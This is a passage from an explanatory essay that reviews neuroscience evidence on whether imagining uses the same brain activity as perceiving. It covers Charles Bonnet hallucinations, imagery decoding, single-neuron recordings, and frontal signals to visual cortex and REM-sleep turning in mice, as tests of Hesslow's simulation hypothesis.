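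The usual explanation for hallucinations after sight loss is that visual cortex becomes too easily excited without its normal input. Something like this happens in people with healthy eyes. After a short time in the dark, a weaker magnetic pulse over the visual cortex than before is enough to make them see a flash of light. But many people lose their sight and never hallucinate, so lost input cannot be the whole explanation.

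A 2025 study by daSilva Morgan and colleagues compared 19 people who had the syndrome with 18 people with eye disease who had never hallucinated. The groups were similar in age and sharpness of vision, and nobody was completely blind. If an excitable visual cortex causes the hallucinations, the people with the syndrome should have seen flashes at weaker magnetic pulses than the other group. The difference between the groups was small and could easily have been due to chance. Among the people with the syndrome, though, those who needed weaker pulses tended to have more severe hallucinations.

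Other measurements also gave mixed results. Alpha rhythms at the back of the head normally weaken when people open their eyes. They fell by about 34% in the comparison group but only 11% in people with the syndrome. Their early visual areas also responded less to a checkerboard. daSilva Morgan and colleagues suggest that these areas were already so active that the checkerboard could add little.

A smaller response could also mean that the areas were less excitable. *Neurochemistry and functional connectivity in the brain*, which compared six people with the syndrome and six without it, instead reports stronger responses to pictures in people with the syndrome. It found no difference in the amount of GABA, a chemical that reduces activity in neurons. If researchers treat both stronger and weaker responses as signs of an excitable cortex, it is hard for any result to count against the explanation.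 Measuring people during hallucinations would help, but only two of the 19 people in the larger study were hallucinating at the time.

### Hallucinations that follow the eyes

These hallucinations are also relevant to O'Regan and Noë's view that seeing depends on how sensory input changes when we move. A real chair stays where it is when we look away from it. Four of the five people with the syndrome in Hahamy and colleagues' study said their hallucinations moved with their gaze. Lullin saw a blue handkerchief whose size depended on where in the room it seemed to be. These images behaved more like the afterimage of a bright lamp than like real objects.

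The sensorimotor view predicts this kind of difference. But the fifth person's hallucinations did not move with her gaze, even though she could not perceive any light. This makes it harder to argue that images stay in place only when there is a real scene. It would also be useful to know whether the things she saw looked the same when she looked back at them, but her hallucinations changed so often that this might be difficult to test.

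### The missing hand

Phantom limbs, which Grush discussed, are a similar case for touch. Primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin and joints, contains a rough map of the body in which each finger has its own area. For a long time, many neuroscientists thought that neighbouring body parts took over the hand's area after an amputation.

Most of the evidence for this had come from comparing people who had lost an arm with people who had not. In a 2025 study, Hunter Schone and colleagues scanned the same people before and after they lost an arm, and found that the brain's map of the hand remained very similar. This is strong evidence for the claim about patterns, because it compares activity after the amputation with activity from the same person's real hand. The people could also feel the phantom hand they were trying to move, so they had an experience that matched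 the activity.

But after an amputation, the cut ends of the nerves that served the hand remain in the stump and can still send signals to the brain. When someone tries to move a phantom finger, the remaining arm muscles may also contract, which produces more signals. Researchers could temporarily block the nerves with a local anaesthetic and see whether the pattern remains. If it does, they would still need to find out whether the attempt to move produces it. If so, phantom hands would be especially relevant to Hesslow's ideas about action.

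### Looking for dreams in the visual cortex

In 2013 Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues used decoding to study the images people see as they fall asleep. They trained classifiers on brain activity from people looking at pictures while awake. They also let the same people fall asleep in the scanner, woke them repeatedly and asked what they had just been seeing. The classifiers could use the brain activity just before each awakening to identify the kinds of things people reported, more often than expected by chance.

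This experiment supports all three claims. Visual cortex was active, its activity partly resembled the activity produced by seeing particular kinds of things, and people reported matching experiences. The match was far from perfect and held only for broad categories, so a classifier that detects a car in a dream does not show that the brain has reproduced the sight of a particular car.

The images people see as they fall asleep may also differ from the long, story-like dreams they have later in the night. In *Memory reactivations during sleep*, Picard-Deland, Bernardi and colleagues describe the early images as brief and quick to change. People recall the most vivid dreams from REM sleep, when the eyes move rapidly and the muscles are relaxed. They report a dream after more than 80% of awakenings from REM sleep and about half of those from other stages. Picard-Deland and colleagues conclude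 from several kinds of evidence that dreaming of something may activate the same brain areas as experiencing it while awake.

Sleep does not cut off the senses, either. In one laboratory study, people learned to associate the smell of roses with pictures of the countryside. When they smelled roses in their sleep, they dreamed about the countryside more often. In another study, quietly playing the soundtrack of a stressful film during REM sleep led people to dream about the film more often. Most of the dream content must still have come from within the brain, since neither a smell nor a soundtrack supplies images. But we can't assume that a dream is free of outside influence just because the dreamer's eyes are closed.

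Dreams also tend to be less stable than real scenes. According to Picard-Deland and colleagues, places in dreams are often vague and change without explanation. More than 80% of dreams contain something people can trace to a memory, but fewer than 2% closely repeat a real event. The instability fits the sensorimotor view, and the mixing of memories fits Hesslow's suggestion that we can combine parts of familiar experiences.

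### From seeing things to thinking with them

We can learn little about thought from this activity unless people can also use it for their own purposes. Someone planning a journey chooses which route to imagine and can stop to compare it with another. The people in the blindfold experiment could not make their hallucinations appear or disappear, and people with Charles Bonnet syndrome usually feel that they are watching events they cannot influence. Even Kraemer's volunteers apparently continued the familiar songs without meaning to.

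Lucid dreams are an exception, because the dreamers know they are dreaming and can decide to do something. Researchers time a task in a lucid dream by asking the dreamer to move their eyes in an agreed way at the start and end. According to Picard-Deland and colleagues, counting takes about as long in a lucid dream as it does awake, while walking takes longer. These dreamers carry out a chosen action in an imagined setting while their bodies lie almost still, which is close to what Hesslow means by simulation. But timing alone does not show what their sensory cortex is doing.

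Recordings from rodents suggest another way activity without input might help with planning. When a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire in a particular order, and they often fire in the same order later, when the rat is resting or asleep. Researchers have also recorded sequences that correspond to routes the animal could take but has never tried. If similar sequences occurred in Tolman's rats at the junction, they might have helped the rats choose between the light and dark boxes.

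However, these sequences do not exactly match simulated perception. Most of the evidence comes from the hippocampus, though researchers have also found reactivated memories in visual cortex. The sequences can run up to ten times faster than the original experience, whereas people in the first walking experiment took almost as long to imagine a walk as to take it. Picard-Deland and colleagues doubt that people experience such sequences directly as dreams. A sequence for an untried route also suggests that the animal has more than a record of which sights followed which turns. It may have something like Tolman's map, or it may be combining pieces of different journeys.

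Hahamy and colleagues also tested voluntary imagery by asking all the volunteers to close their eyes and imagine faces, houses, objects and patterns. This activated both early and later visual areas in the blind volunteers, but mainly the later ones in the sighted volunteers. The groups were small, and a direct comparison between the sighted volunteers and the people with Charles Bonnet syndrome found no significant difference. But if losing sight makes early visual cortex easier to activate, results from blind people may be misleading about what happens in the brain when a sighted person imagines a face.

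## Is imagining the same brain activity as perceiving?

When Hahamy and colleagues asked sighted volunteers to imagine faces and houses, activity rose mainly in later visual areas. Whether this supports Hesslow's hypothesis depends on how closely he thinks imagining matches perceiving. He first called the two "essentially the same", apart from what starts the activity. By 2012 he was a little more cautious and wrote of "the same kind of processes" and of activity that "resembles" normal perception.

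Imagining and perceiving could be the same brain activity in several senses. Imagining a dog might use the same brain areas as seeing one, but that would be weak evidence that the activity is the same, because one area can be active in different ways at different times. Imagining might produce the same pattern of activity within those areas, or make the same neurons fire in the same way. Or it might have the same effects on what we do and perceive next. Hesslow's hypothesis depends most on the effects being the same, because in his account a simulated perception has to lead to the next simulated action, just as a real perception would.

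### Which areas become active

The first evidence was about which brain areas are active when people imagine something. In 1977 Davidson and Schwartz recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people imagined flashes of light or someone touching their arm. Imagined flashes increased activity over the visual cortex, and imagined touches increased it over the area that receives signals from the arm. In 1993 the groups of Stephen Kosslyn and Denis Le Bihan used brain scans to study visual imagery and visual memory, and Hesslow cites both as showing strong activity in V1. In 2000 Kathleen O'Craven and Nancy Kanwisher reported that imagining faces and places activates the areas that respond to seeing them. The same year, Ishai and colleagues found that seeing faces, houses and chairs produces slightly different patterns of activity, and that these differences also appear when people imagine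 them.

Researchers still accept most of this, but they disagree about V1. In *Visual mental imagery engages the left fusiform gyrus*, Spagna, Hajhajate and colleagues (2021) combined the results of 27 fMRI experiments that compared visual imagery with a control task or with rest. They took the published points of highest activity from each experiment, treated each point as a blurred ball, and looked for places where the balls overlapped more than chance would predict. They found such places in the frontal and parietal lobes and in the left fusiform gyrus, a strip on the underside of the brain that helps us recognise objects, but not in early visual cortex.

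They had expected this because of the effects of brain damage. Some people who are blind because their visual cortex no longer works on either side still describe vivid mental images. People more often lose their imagery after damage further forward, especially in the left temporal lobe. *Lesions Causing Aphantasia are Connected to the Fusiform Imagery Node* (2026) examined 12 people who lost their imagery through brain damage. The damage included the left fusiform region in only five of them, but in all 12 it affected areas whose activity is normally linked to activity in that region.

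However, other results suggest that V1 is involved in imagery. *The neural correlates of visual imagery*, a 2018 analysis that used the same general method as Spagna and colleagues, found that V1 was typically active during imagery, even with eyes closed. Kosslyn and colleagues also found in 1999 that magnetic pulses over V1 interfered with imagery. Even Spagna and colleagues' 2021 results contain a hint of activity near V1. When they pooled visual and motor imagery, they found consistent activity in the front part of the left calcarine sulcus, the groove that V1 lies along. Oddly, this activity also appeared for motor imagery alone, but not for visual imagery alone.

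The fusiform result is also somewhat uncertain. The fusiform gyrus did not stand out across the ten experiments that compared visual imagery with simple rest, perhaps because there were too few of them. *Visual imagery of familiar people and places in category selective cortex* (2025) found only limited evidence that imagery depends more on the left side of the brain, although it compared two kinds of imagery with each other rather than with rest.

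### A pattern without a rise in activity

Even if imagery does not raise the average activity of V1, V1 could still contain information about what someone is imagining. An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. Each voxel in V1 contains cells that respond most strongly to edges at many different angles, but by chance it may have slightly more cells for one angle than another.

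When someone remembers a line that leans left, activity in four neighbouring voxels might change by +2, −2, +2 and −2 units. When the person remembers a line that leans right, it might change by −2, +2, −2 and +2. The average change is zero both times, so a study measuring only average activity would detect no change, but a classifier that compares the four values could easily tell the two memories apart.

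In 2009, Stephenie Harrison and Frank Tong had people remember the angle of a striped pattern, or grating, after it had disappeared. According to *Discriminating orientation information with phase consistency in alpha and low-gamma frequency bands*, they could decode the remembered angle from areas V1 to V4 even when overall activity was low. *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory* lists several later studies that also decoded remembered angles from V1.

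Spagna and colleagues could not have detected such patterns, because their method used only the places where activity rose. They also left out 15 studies that had used only other methods, such as decoding or measuring a few areas chosen in advance. They had a good reason to leave out studies of preselected areas, since researchers who measure only V1 cannot find activity anywhere else. But these limits mean that their result and Harrison and Tong's can both be correct.

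Decoding also tests Hesslow's claim better than average activity does. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* (2026) cites several studies in which classifiers trained only on brain activity from seeing could also identify what people imagined. Thomas Naselaris and colleagues could tell apart many of the famous paintings that people were imagining, based on how voxels in early visual cortex respond to edges at different angles.

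But a classifier can succeed when the two patterns share only part of their structure. In *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts*, Duan and Curtis (2024) tested which part is shared. When someone looks at a grating, the pattern in visual cortex depends partly on the grating's angle and partly on incidental features, such as the shape of its edges. Duan and Curtis used gratings with the same angle but different incidental features. These features should affect the memory pattern if people remember a grating by keeping the original sensory activity going, but not if they keep only the angle. Duan and Curtis concluded that people keep something more abstract than the original percept.

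This finding complicates both sides of the debate about the format of thought. The memory was in early visual cortex, where Hesslow would expect it, but it resembled a written note of the angle ("tilted 30 degrees to the left") more than a faded copy of the grating. The memory may also have little to do with experience, since researchers have decoded remembered angles from early visual cortex in people with weak imagery too.

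### How imagery might affect V1

The changes that fMRI measures do not necessarily mean that neurons are sending more spikes, the electrical pulses they use to signal. Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson (2026) point out in *Spiking the Mind* that nobody has recorded spikes from early visual areas in people while they imagined something.

Koenig-Robert and colleagues doubt that imagining a red apple makes the cells for red in V1 fire more. Many researchers have assumed that imagery is perception in reverse, with signals travelling from the front of the brain back to visual cortex and making the cells for red fire more. The fibres that carry signals back to early visual areas outnumber those that carry signals forward, but their effects are weaker and slower. They mostly adjust how strongly a cell responds to its other input, often by reducing the response, and seldom make the cell fire without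 that input.

Koenig-Robert and colleagues propose that imagery instead reshapes the existing activity in V1. For example, the returning signals might reduce firing more in cells that prefer other angles than in cells that prefer the imagined one. The pattern would then look more like the response to a line at that angle, although no cell fired more than before. This could explain why imagined content can be decoded from V1 even though average activity there often stays the same, and why mental images are usually fainter than real sights. The researchers think imagery does make neurons fire more in higher visual areas and in areas that process motion.

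Hesslow's idea that perception can continue without sensory input fits well with the organised activity that researchers have recorded in the visual cortex of ferrets and cats when the animals had no visual input. But in humans it is still a hypothesis, and the recordings that could test it are very rare.

The dispute about V1 remains open in 2026. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* suggests that V1 may take part only when people have to imagine fine detail. If so, imagining the curl of someone's hair should involve V1 more than imagining a house in general. Supporters of the fusiform view have also started to rely on patterns of activity, not just average activity. According to *The Fusiform Imagery Node*, people have more vivid images when activity in their left fusiform region during imagery more closely resembles its activity during perception.

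Hesslow could accept that view, because the fusiform gyrus is part of the visual cortex and his hypothesis does not single out V1. Anderson, Salvo and colleagues (2026) raise a greater problem for him in *Mental imagery and perception overlap within transmodal association networks*. They used brain scans to compare activity when people imagined various scenarios with activity when people looked at scenes or listened to speech. Imagining and perceiving overlapped mostly in networks that combine information from several senses, and much less in the sensory areas next to them. For speech, the overlap was in the language network.

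This suggests that much of the overlap between imagining a conversation and hearing one may come from understanding the words, not processing the sound. Anderson and colleagues looked at where activity rose, so they may have missed patterns of the kind Harrison and Tong found. Even so, Hesslow says that simulated perception happens in sensory cortex, so those patterns would have to account for most of it for him to be right.

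### Recording from the same neurons

Even if two patterns on a scan match perfectly, different neurons may have produced them. Varun Wadia and colleagues addressed this problem in *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* (*Science*, April 2026) by recording from 714 single neurons in 16 people with epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes in these patients to find the source of their seizures. The neurons were in the ventral temporal cortex, which includes the fusiform gyrus and helps us recognise objects.

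The researchers first had to work out what the neurons were responding to. They showed people 500 pictures of things like animals, faces, plants and musical instruments. They ran the same pictures through AlexNet, an artificial neural network trained to classify images, and used its internal activity to describe each picture with 50 numbers. These numbers gave each picture a position in a 50-dimensional space, where objects with similar visual features were close together.

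Most of the neurons that responded to pictures used what the researchers call an axis code. Each of these neurons has a preferred direction, or axis, in the space of objects. The further along this axis an object lies, the more the neuron fires:

firing rate = baseline + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅₀f₅₀

The f values are the 50 numbers that describe the picture, and the w values give the direction of the neuron's axis.

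Suppose each object were described by only two numbers, one for how animal-like it is and one for how long and thin it is. The real numbers don't have such neat meanings. A snake scores 3 and 4, so it raises the firing of a neuron with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 units. A flute scores −1 and 7, so it raises the firing by the same amount, 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 7 = 5. This neuron cannot distinguish a snake from a flute, but a neuron with a different axis can, and a group of neurons together can identify the object.

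To find a neuron's axis, the researchers took the 50 numbers for each picture, multiplied them by how far the neuron's response was above or below its average, and added up the results across pictures. They counted the neuron as "axis-tuned" only if its firing followed this axis more closely than in 99% of shuffled versions of the data. Of 456 neurons that responded selectively to pictures, 367 (about 80%) were axis-tuned. The researchers also used the axes to create artificial pictures that made particular neurons fire especially strongly. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* independently found axis coding in the human fusiform gyrus, though in a smaller share of recording channels (41% on the left and 44% on the right).

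Six of the 16 people then took part in the imagery test. Wadia (2024) describes the procedure in *How we imagine*, the doctoral thesis that formed the core of the paper. Participants looked at two of the pictures several times, then spent 30 seconds searching for a hidden object in a puzzle. The search made it less likely that activity left over from the pictures would affect the results. Participants then closed their eyes and imagined the two objects in turn, for five seconds each, switching when the experimenter told them to.

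Of the 107 axis-tuned neurons recorded during this test, 43 (about 40%) became active again. These neurons tended to fire more when the person imagined an object that lay far along their axis, just as they had when the person saw it. The researchers could also use the activity to pick out pictures similar to what people were imagining. According to the Simons Foundation, which helped fund the work, the mistakes were often close, such as a pot instead of a teacup.

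This is the best evidence so far that imagining and perceiving can use the same neurons in the same way. It is weaker evidence against Pylyshyn, whose view allows some overlap in areas like this one.

But Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, a commentary on the study, stress that a visual code explained the activity better than a code based on meaning. This comparison matters because a pot and a teacup are related in meaning as well as in shape. The study still doesn't show that the activity is necessary for imagining, because the researchers recorded from the neurons and did not disturb them.

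### The other 60%

Most of the axis-tuned neurons did not become active again during imagining, which seems to count against the idea that imagining is the same brain activity as perceiving. But Fleming and Dijkstra think the 40% that did is most likely a lower bound, because of noise in the recordings and the choice of computational model.

There are other reasons to expect an underestimate. A picture appears on a screen at a known moment, but someone given five seconds to imagine a teacup might form a clear image for only one second. Wadia notes that the methods in the thesis tested for changes in average firing and could not show what happened on individual attempts. People also imagined only six to eight objects, and some neurons may not have responded strongly to any of them. It would be useful to show people the same few pictures again and see how many of the 107 neurons pass the same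 test. If only 60% did, 40% during imagery would be quite impressive.

The percentage also depends on the analysis. In the thesis, which reports earlier data from five people, 44 of 92 axis-tuned neurons (about 48%) became active again. Their preferences during seeing and imagining had an average correlation of 0.38, and the match was statistically significant for only 21 of the 44. With so few objects per person, a weak correlation for a single neuron does not mean much, but these results do not suggest an exact replay.

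Some neurons were active when people imagined objects but not when they saw them, which noise cannot easily explain. So imagining an object does not just activate some of the neurons that are active when seeing it. The recordings from the motor cortex during imagined wrist movements had a similar mixture, with some activity common to both tasks and some specific to each.

A neuron that takes part in two tasks might use a different code in each. She, Benna and colleagues (2024) found in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* that neurons in the corresponding part of the monkey brain carry codes for perception and for memory at different times. Wadia and colleagues' results are important because the team tested the code as well as the neurons, at least for objects that people had seen shortly before.

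The results may not apply equally to everyone. Four of the five participants in the thesis filled in a questionnaire about how vivid their mental images were, and all four scored very high. The pictures were also still and flat, while a planned journey or an imagined conversation changes from moment to moment.

### What imagining does to later perception and movement

If imagining activates much of the machinery of perception, it should have some of the same effects. One of Hesslow's examples is Finke's 1979 finding that people adapt to prisms even if they only imagine missing the target. Hesslow calls the experiments "rigorously controlled" but cites no replication of them.

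Pylyshyn's argument about tacit knowledge suggests another explanation. Someone who imagines their finger landing to the right of the target may deliberately aim further left next time. After ordinary prism adaptation, people who take the prisms off miss in the opposite direction for a while, even though they are trying to hit the target. An aftereffect like this is harder to produce on purpose, so it is much better evidence than an improvement while the prisms are on, especially if people do not know to expect it.

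Vision has similar aftereffects. If you watch a waterfall for a minute and then look at the rocks beside it, they seem to drift upwards. The usual explanation is that the cells that respond to downward motion have become less responsive. Koenig-Robert and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Jonathan Winawer and colleagues in which people imagined moving stripes and then judged which way some dots were moving. Their judgments shifted away from the imagined direction, as happens after real motion. In a 2009 study by Mohr and colleagues, imagining tilted lines made real lines seem to tilt slightly the other way.

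Perceiving also affects imagining. Seurinck and colleagues found in 2011 that people took longer to rotate objects mentally after watching real motion, and linked this to an area of visual cortex that processes motion. If activity in visual cortex were only a by-product of abstract thought, as the by-product objection claims, it is not obvious why tiring the cells that detect motion should slow the thought. But a motion aftereffect might simply distract people from the task, so it would help to know whether it also slows equally difficult tasks that involve no imagined movement.

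In Winawer's study, imagining motion had the kind of effect that follows prolonged viewing, but imagining a pattern can also make it easier to see. In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different pattern, such as green vertical stripes and red horizontal ones, and people usually see one at a time, with the two alternating. Joel Pearson and colleagues found in 2008 that people who first imagined one of the patterns were more likely to see that one.

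Koenig-Robert and colleagues think the difference depends on the brain area. They attribute the aftereffects to higher or motion-sensitive areas, where imagery makes cells fire and so tires them. They attribute the effect on rivalry to V1, where imagery only changes the balance between cells. This is plausible, but most of these studies measured what people saw, not where in the brain the effect occurred. One study found that imagined motion also influenced rivalry, and Koenig-Robert and colleagues assign that result to V1. Until researchers can locate the effects independently, they can too easily fit each new result into one of the two groups.

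### Telling imagination from reality

We don't step aside for an imagined dog as we might for one we see. A strict version of Hesslow's claim would make this difference hard to explain, since the brain could hardly treat two identical states differently.

Imagining may produce weaker signals in the brain than perceiving does. Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming developed this idea in 2023, and Dijkstra and colleagues took it further in 2025. They propose that the brain compares the strength of a sensory signal with a "reality threshold". Signals above the threshold seem real, and weaker ones seem imagined.

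Suppose the threshold is 10 units. Imagining a striped pattern produces a signal of 6, so the pattern seems imagined. A very faint real pattern produces a signal of 5, so the person does not notice it. If the brain adds the two signals, someone who imagines the stripes while looking at the faint pattern gets 11, and may think they see it clearly. The theory therefore predicts that people will sometimes mistake imagination for perception, especially when their images are vivid or what they imagine is faintly present.

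Some indirect evidence suggests that the signals combine. In a 1995 study by Ishai and Sagi, people could detect a fainter target when they imagined patterns on either side of it. But they imagined only the neighbouring patterns, so this doesn't show that they mistook a mental image for something they saw.

The recordings from single neurons suggest that imagining and seeing differ in more than the strength of activity, at least in the ventral temporal cortex. Wadia told NPR that the neurons that became active again did so "with roughly equal strength", according to Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path*. Yet a classifier needed only a small number of neurons to tell whether someone was seeing an object or imagining it. Fleming and Dijkstra conclude that this area contains enough information to separate the two, but say it is unclear what information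 the classifier used. An obvious possibility is that it used the neurons that were active in only one task.

Signals might still be weaker overall if imagery adds little or no firing in V1. This would fit Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which activity seems to build up in early visual cortex before a hallucination, and the images look as if they are out in the world. Perhaps strong activity in early visual areas helps make an experience seem external. However, evidence from three people is limited, and some people can still imagine vividly after losing their visual cortex, so such activity is not necessary for a vivid image.

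People's beliefs also depend on more than the signal. The volunteers who saw dazzling sunsets behind their blindfolds knew the sunsets were not real. Someone who has shut their eyes and just decided to imagine a dog has plenty of other evidence that no dog is there.

A difference in strength would not be a problem for Hesslow. Like James, he can treat imagining as a milder form of perceiving, and his theory works as long as simulated perceptions are strong enough to influence what comes next. Weaker ones may even work better. Tolman's rats had to fear the imagined box enough not to turn left, but if they had responded exactly as they would inside the real box, they might have frozen at the junction.

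The neurons that fire only during imagery, and the possible difference in how V1 works, are harder to describe as differences of degree. They count against the claim that imagining is the same activity as perceiving with a different cause. But they are compatible with Hesslow's more cautious claim that imagining and perceiving are similar, as long as the activity the two share is what leads to the next thought or action.

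Hesslow's hypothesis also predicts that the signal activating visual neurons during imagining will often come from the parts of the frontal lobes that prepare actions. In Wadia and colleagues' experiment, people imagined an object when told to, and the recordings do not show how the instruction reached the visual neurons. Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) reports that the team now plans to look for the source of the signal.

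## Do unexecuted actions set off perception?

Hesslow's third assumption, anticipation, is that the signal that starts a mental image often comes from an action the brain is preparing, such as looking at a cup or reaching for one. Imagery could use the visual system even if this assumption were false, because the signal might equally come from memory, attention or an internal model of the kind Grush describes.

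This assumption is the least supported of the three. A good test of it would need an action that a person or animal prepares but does not carry out, a recording from sensory cortex, and some evidence that the activity there resembles what the finished action would have caused. No experiment described below has all three.

### Hands, glasses and eyes

Much of the indirect evidence that Hesslow cited in 2012 comes from psychology. In 1998 Wexler and colleagues found that turning an object by hand interfered with mental rotation. Hesslow thinks the pattern of interference suggests that a simulated movement controls the rotation people see in their minds. This fits his explanation of Shepard and Metzler's results. But both tasks require people to keep track of a direction of turning, so people might confuse the two directions even if they represent them in an abstract format.

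In 1999 Schwartz and Black asked people how far they could tilt a glass of water before it spilled. People did better when they imagined moving the glass. It is not obvious why this would help if they were relying only on facts they could state about water and glasses. Preparing the movement seems to have let them use knowledge that they otherwise could not. But that knowledge might have been a feeling in the hand for the right angle, with no simulated sight of the water.

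Some patients who are unaware that brain damage has paralysed one side of their body give a more direct description of perceiving an action they do not perform. Hesslow notes that when they try to move the arm, some apparently feel it moving although it stays still. Gandevia's paralysed volunteers also felt movements that did not happen, but in the wrong direction. A learned link between an action and its usual result should not produce that error. The patients' brain damage might also have affected their ability to notice that the arm was still.

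Eye movements provide more evidence. When people memorise a scene and then recall it while looking at a blank screen, their eyes tend to move as though they were looking from one object to the next. Johansson and colleagues reported in 2006 that this also happens when people imagine a new scene from a spoken description, even in complete darkness. These people had never seen the scene, so they could not have been repeating eye movements they made while viewing it. Laeng and Teodorescu found in 2002 that how accurately people remembered a scene was related to how closely their eye movements during recall matched those they had made while viewing it.

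Hesslow takes these results to support, or at least be consistent with, the idea that actions drive simulated perception. His caution is justified, because the image might cause the eye movements instead of the other way around. Someone who has already pictured a tree on the left may look left because the tree seems to be there. Stopping people from moving their eyes is a better test than watching them, since recall should suffer if the movements help produce the images. But even if recall did not suffer, Hesslow could say that people had still prepared the movements. To settle the matter, researchers would have to record the preparation and the visual activity together to see which came first.

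### From the frontal cortex to V1

In 2012 nobody knew much about what the fibres from the frontal lobes to sensory cortex do. A 2017 paper by Marcus Leinweber and colleagues reports recordings from such fibres in mice. The paper is also a chapter of Attinger's thesis *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex for Visual Flow Predictions* (2018).

They first traced which cells send fibres to V1. About 6% of the cells they found were in a frontal region that includes part of the secondary motor cortex. In rats, stimulating this part of the brain makes the head and eyes move. The region had about twice as many of these cells as the relay that carries signals from the eyes to V1, so the pathway is large enough to carry fairly detailed information.

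The researchers then gave the frontal cells a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, and recorded the activity of about 6,000 of these cells' fibres in V1. The 10 mice had their heads fixed but could run on a ball, and a screen around them showed a pattern that moved past as they ran. On average, activity in the fibres began to rise about 900 milliseconds before a mouse started running. Most fibres became active only once the mouse was running, but 30% became active earlier.

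These signals affect V1. When Leinweber and colleagues used a drug to silence the frontal region, V1 cells responded less strongly when the mice started to run. The mice also ran more slowly, but the response was still weaker when the researchers compared runs at similar speeds. In another experiment, they used light to activate the fibres directly. About 13% of the recorded V1 cells responded, and these cells also tended to be more active than others when the mice started running.

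For Hesslow, the connection should also depend on what the animal has learned. To test something close to this, the researchers trained mice to steer through a virtual tunnel. In the right V1, which receives signals from the left side of the scene, most of the fibres related to steering were more active during right turns, which make that side move past faster. Other mice trained in a tunnel where left and right were swapped, so that left turns had this effect. By the end of training, most of the fibres in their right V1 were more active during left turns. The change was larger in mice that had become better at the task.

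So the signal depends partly on what the mouse usually sees when it turns, as anticipation requires. *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry*, a review, concludes that the signal also depends on what the mouse has just been seeing, and so is not purely a copy of the motor command. This fits Hesslow's account, in which the situation matters as well as the motor command.

One result is less favourable to Hesslow's hypothesis. When the tunnel walls were plain grey, so that nothing appeared to move as the mice turned, the fibres did not show the reversed preference. His hypothesis requires learned links to work without the usual input, but here the new link seemed to disappear along with the input. Hesslow could reply that a mouse in a grey tunnel has no reason to expect the walls to move past. Researchers could test this by showing the patterned walls until just before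 a turn and then removing them.

The frontal signal may also excite the wrong V1 cells for simulated perception. If the pattern on the screen suddenly stops while a mouse is running, some V1 cells become more active. Leinweber and colleagues think running excites these cells and the moving pattern inhibits them, so the two effects normally cancel out. Silencing the frontal region weakened the cells' response, so it probably provides part of the excitation. But if the moving pattern inhibits these cells, exciting them is closer to what happens when the mouse expects to see movement and does not than to what happens when it sees the pattern move. For simulated perception, the frontal signal would have to excite other cells in the way that real movement does.

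When the researchers activated the fibres in mice steering through the tunnel, the mice turned right if the fibres were in the left V1 and left if they were in the right V1. The mice may have seemed to see the scene moving as it does during an unwanted turn and tried to correct their course. But a mouse cannot confirm that it saw anything, and the stimulation might have caused the turns in some other way.

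*Recruitment of frontal sensory circuits during visual discrimination* instead compares the pathway's effects to attention, which helps the brain process one part of a scene more thoroughly. Attention alone would not explain why V1 becomes active when a mouse runs in the dark. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* says this activity may come from copies of motor commands or from predictions of what the animal will see. The same fibres could be involved in both attention and prediction.

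All the mice in these experiments actually ran or turned. Activity that begins before a run may be part of preparing it, but we cannot tell from these results what happens when an animal prepares to run and then stays still. It is also unclear how far the results apply to people. When the paper appeared, nobody had described a similar direct connection to V1 in primates, and the signal might have to travel through other visual areas before reaching V1.

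### Mice that turn in their sleep

Researchers can use REM sleep to study actions without movement, because the body lies mostly still except for the eyes. They have long disagreed about whether these eye movements follow what sleepers look at in their dreams. When experimenters woke people and asked where they had been looking, the answers matched the eye movements in some studies but not in others. According to UCSF's *Eye Movements in REM Sleep Mimic Gazes in the Dream World* (2022), many researchers dismissed the movements as random, or thought they might keep the eyelids lubricated.

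Senzai and Scanziani (2022), in *A cognitive process occurring during sleep revealed by rapid eye movements*, avoided the need for dream reports by recording from head direction cells in the thalamus, deep in the brains of mice. One cell is most active when the mouse faces north, for example, and another when it faces east, so researchers can work out which way the mouse is facing from the activity of the whole group.

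The researchers trained a program to read head direction from this activity in six awake mice, with an average error of about 10 degrees. When they used the same program on the mice during REM sleep, the direction it gave kept changing at speeds similar to real turns, although the mice were not turning their heads.

Small cameras could record the eyes because mice do not always close them when they sleep. The researchers looked at eye movements that came at least 400 milliseconds after the previous one. When the eyes moved clockwise, the direction signal usually turned clockwise too, and larger eye movements went with larger turns. The eyes and head also turn together in awake mice. Most of the eye movements that followed soon after went the opposite way and brought the eyes back towards the centre. This may help explain why earlier studies of people gave such mixed results, since a sleeper's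 eyes could often be moving opposite to the turn in the dream.

The match does not show whether an action changes the direction signal or the other way round. In *The brain simulates actions and their consequences during REM sleep* (2024), Senzai and Scanziani looked for the action in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that sends commands for turning the head and eyes. This preprint does not seem to have appeared in a journal by December 2026.

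The researchers recorded from 350 cells in the left superior colliculus of eight mice. While the mice were awake, 170 of these cells changed their activity around the time of a head turn. Most preferred clockwise turns, and when many of those cells fired together, a clockwise turn became about 2.4 times as likely. During REM sleep, the cells fired together in similar bursts. In five mice, the researchers also recorded from head direction cells. Most of the turning cells changed their activity when the direction signal turned. A cell that preferred clockwise turns in the waking animal usually preferred clockwise turns of the signal during sleep.

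To test whether the superior colliculus was causing these turns, the researchers injected a drug into its right side to stop the cells there from firing. Each side mainly turns the animal towards the opposite side, so the left side could still command clockwise turns. If commands from the superior colliculus turn the direction signal, the signal should now turn clockwise more often, and it did in all four mice. Sometimes it made one full circle after another while the mouse slept.

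This is the best evidence so far that a movement command can have some of its usual effects in the brain even when the movement does not happen. The head was still, so the balance organs in the inner ear could not have detected a turn. The eyes did move, but mice have no sensors in their eye muscles that could signal this to the brain. Silencing half of the superior colliculus might have unbalanced the direction signal in some other way, but the recordings from the turning cells make this less likely.

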